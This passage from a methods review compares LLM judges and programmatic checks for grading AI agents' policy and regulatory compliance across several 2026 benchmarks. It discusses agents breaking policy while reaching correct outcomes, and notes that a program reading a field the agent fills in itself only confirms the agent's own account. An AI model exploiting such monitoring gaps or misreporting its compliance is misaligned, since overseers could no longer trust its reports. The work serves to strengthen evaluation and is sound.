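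The narrower criterion also misses violations that happen to produce the correct final state. For example, the assistant might pay $260 without checking for approval when the manager had approved the price. The same assistant will overpay the next employee who has no approval. Im cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the actions that changed data violated the policy, even when the final state was correct.

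### A judge that agreed with a person

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, report much better agreement. Their benchmark, released in September, has 4,435 questions that contain a hidden legal problem under Chinese or EU law. In one, a company wants to lower candidates' scores because of their previous salaries. Each question comes with points that a good answer must include, such as the need for human review of important decisions, and points that it must not include. An LLM judge decides which of these points appear in the answer, which gives the score:

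score = 0.6 × share of required points included + 0.4 × share of prohibited points avoided

The researchers compared the automatic judge with a human grader on 36 answers. The weighted kappa was 0.79, and the average gap between their scores was 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The published examples each have three required points, so one point is worth 0.6/3 = 0.2. The error figures are consistent with the judge and the person differing by one required point on nine of the 36 answers, with the judge more generous on seven of the nine. That is good agreement for this kind of task.

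However, a legal expert wrote all 36 answers, whereas the benchmark is meant to grade models' answers. The legal experts who answered questions for the benchmark's human baseline never included a prohibited point. If the 36 answers also contain none, the check shows that the judge can detect required points but reveals little about whether it can detect prohibited ones.

### Why both results can be true

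The judges had very different tasks. The judge in EADC checked a short answer for a few listed points, while the judge in Im's study read a long conversation and decided whether anything had gone wrong, with no list of what to look for.

Other comparisons suggest that judges do better with narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether a response contained one specified violation. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between annotators. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with people on 200 examples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed strongly with people on questions such as which files the agent read, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions over a long log.

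Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations in 318 customer-service conversations for *CompliBench*. For each of the agent's turns, a judge model had to identify the guideline that applied and say whether the agent broke it. GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but got every turn right in only 28% to 47% of conversations. A conversation has about 17 turns, so even a low error rate per turn leads to at least one error in most conversations. The planted violations were also unusually hard to spot, because the researchers looked for ones that another judge model had missed.

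The scales also differ. All of the likely disagreements in EADC are near misses, which lower weighted kappa only a little, but a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't allow for near misses.

The balance of labels matters most when violations are rare. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of three models with human labels on 30 runs by AI agents. The committee agreed with the human labels on 24 runs (80%) but caught only one of the five violations that people had found. Always answering "no violation" would have matched the human labels on 25 runs. The committee's kappa was 0.14, which is a much better measure of its performance than the 80% agreement.

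### Requiring a program and a judge to pass the same run

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the process separately from the outcome. The benchmark, released in October, has 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer reports a mistaken transaction to a bank. If the bank requires written confirmation of a spoken report, US rules oblige it to tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one told the customer this.

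One program checks the outcome. The process has to satisfy both another program, which checks matters such as the order of the steps, and a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which checks the agent's wording against a list:

process passes = program passes AND judge passes

false pass = outcome passes AND process fails

Seven models attempted every task, for 840 runs in total. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but also passed the process check in only 13.8% of all runs. The other 466 right outcomes were false passes, which is 80% of all right outcomes.

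Most of that figure comes from the judge, which alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs. The program alone rejected 38, and both rejected the remaining 99. Using only the program's checks would have given 137 false passes, or 24% of the right outcomes instead of 80%. The main result therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy.

An expert reviewed 120 of the runs and agreed with the judge on 88.3%. A judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with the expert on 77.5%. The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 "fail" verdicts, but would also have failed 10 of the 33 runs that the judge passed. By this measure the judge was slightly lenient, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the number of false passes. But the evidence is limited because all 120 runs came from one model, the researchers had used them to refine the judge's instructions, and the expert was a software engineer rather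 than a lawyer.

Yu and colleagues also changed parts of the test to see how much the scores moved. Normally the agent only drafts a request, and the surrounding software submits it once the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of this drop occurred because the process checks still banned direct submission, so they penalised the agent for using a tool it had been given. After the researchers removed the checks on how the agent submitted a request, the share was 18.3%. The remaining difference could easily be chance, so the result is not strong evidence for preventing the agent from submitting requests.

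The other changes mattered less. When GPT-6 Astra judged 720 of the runs, the share passing both checks rose from 13.9% to 14.7%, and its process verdicts matched the original judge's 92.2% of the time. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the program's results stayed the same. The switch could still raise or lower an individual model's pass rate. GLM-5.1's, for example, rose from 21.7% to 28.3%.

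For six of the seven models, removing any one of the program's rules changed the score by at most five percentage points. The rule with the largest effect requires an insurance agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller may report a claim. This rule comes from a company workflow, not from the cited regulations, so a false pass doesn't necessarily involve a breach of the law.

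### Which rules a program can check

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can decide for themselves which rules should go to the program and which to the judge. A program can check that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". Many rules contain both kinds of condition. For example, a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days requires both a date calculation and a judgment about what is material.

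A model that sends the date calculation to a judge wastes a model call. Sending the question of materiality to a program is worse, because the program might clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict without anyone noticing.

Rhodes split rules into 832 single conditions and had four models label each one as checkable by a fixed procedure or as needing judgment. Repeated runs with different instructions and wordings produced about 22,000 labels. On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, the kappas were 0.20 to 0.50.

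The table shows each model's error rates in per cent. The last column covers the rules of an AI agent that handles credit.

| Model | Regulations: needs judgment, called checkable | Regulations: checkable, called judgment | Agent's rules: needs judgment, called checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus | 6 | 54 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet | 22 | 12 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37 | 24 | 46 |

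GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so a company can't rely on one model to be cautious everywhere. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as one that records whether the customer gave consent. But the agent fills in that field itself, so a program that reads it would only confirm the agent's own account.

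The exact rates are uncertain. The last column is based on 24 conditions, 20 of which come from rules that the original rule set marks as needing both a program and a judge. An LLM supplied the reference labels for the regulations, and the four models are old. When a person, rather than an LLM, sorted 53 FINRA rules, agreement between the models was again weak (0.34 to 0.48), but this time all of them leaned towards caution.

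More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often on regulations but did not make them reliable. They were right on 57.7% of the 71 conditions they newly agreed on, while always answering "checkable" would have been right on 74.6%. Accepting only the conditions that all four models called checkable worked better. On regulations, 97% of the accepted conditions were checkable, although this method found only 21% of the checkable ones. On the agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, 83% of the accepted conditions were checkable.

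Rhodes therefore proposes testing the program that a model writes for each condition. The program must read only fields that the agent can't alter, respond when the facts change, and give the same result when the record is reworded. On the agent's rules, this test rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called checkable. With the test, programs replaced only 27% of the judge's work, compared with 56% under the unanimity rule.

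Benchmark makers can sort their rules by hand before the test, so they have an easier job than a company whose agent meets new rules every day. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 20 policies of an invented flight-booking service. Programs check 16 of them, such as the requirement to quote prices only in US dollars. A judge initially helped with the other four, which include getting the customer's explicit confirmation. After a study with human labels, the researchers also rescored the results using programs alone.

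### Matching the grader to the part of the answer

For a test of rulings, the comparisons suggest splitting each answer into parts and using a program wherever the part has a fixed form.

| Part of the answer | Suitable grader | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling, amount or date | Program | It misreads an unusual format |
| Cited rules | Program with every acceptable set of rules | The list of acceptable sets is incomplete |
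| Missing fact, in the model's own words | Judge that checks for one named fact | It accepts a vague request |
| Order of steps, or changes to data | Program that reads the log | The log leaves out a step |
| Wording of a notice or promise | Judge with a specific checklist | It is too lenient or too strict |
| Reasons for the ruling | Judge that extracts the claims, then a program that compares them with the reference | It misreads a claim |
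| Whether a vague standard is met | Several experts | They disagree |

The reasons need to be graded in two stages because the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested did barely better than guessing at spotting incomplete reasons without a reference. Judges can report what an answer claims more easily than they can decide whether the claims are sufficient.

Any judge still needs to be compared with human graders, on answers from the kinds of models it will grade. A random sample may contain too few violations to be useful, as in the insurance study. A better sample has, say, 50 answers that the judge passed and 50 that it failed, and two people label all 100 without seeing the judge's verdicts. This shows how often each kind of verdict is wrong and how often the two people disagree. The makers should repeat the comparison whenever they change the judge's model or prompt, since adding a policy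 document turned GPT-5.6 Sol from a fairly balanced grader into one that failed most of the correct conversations.
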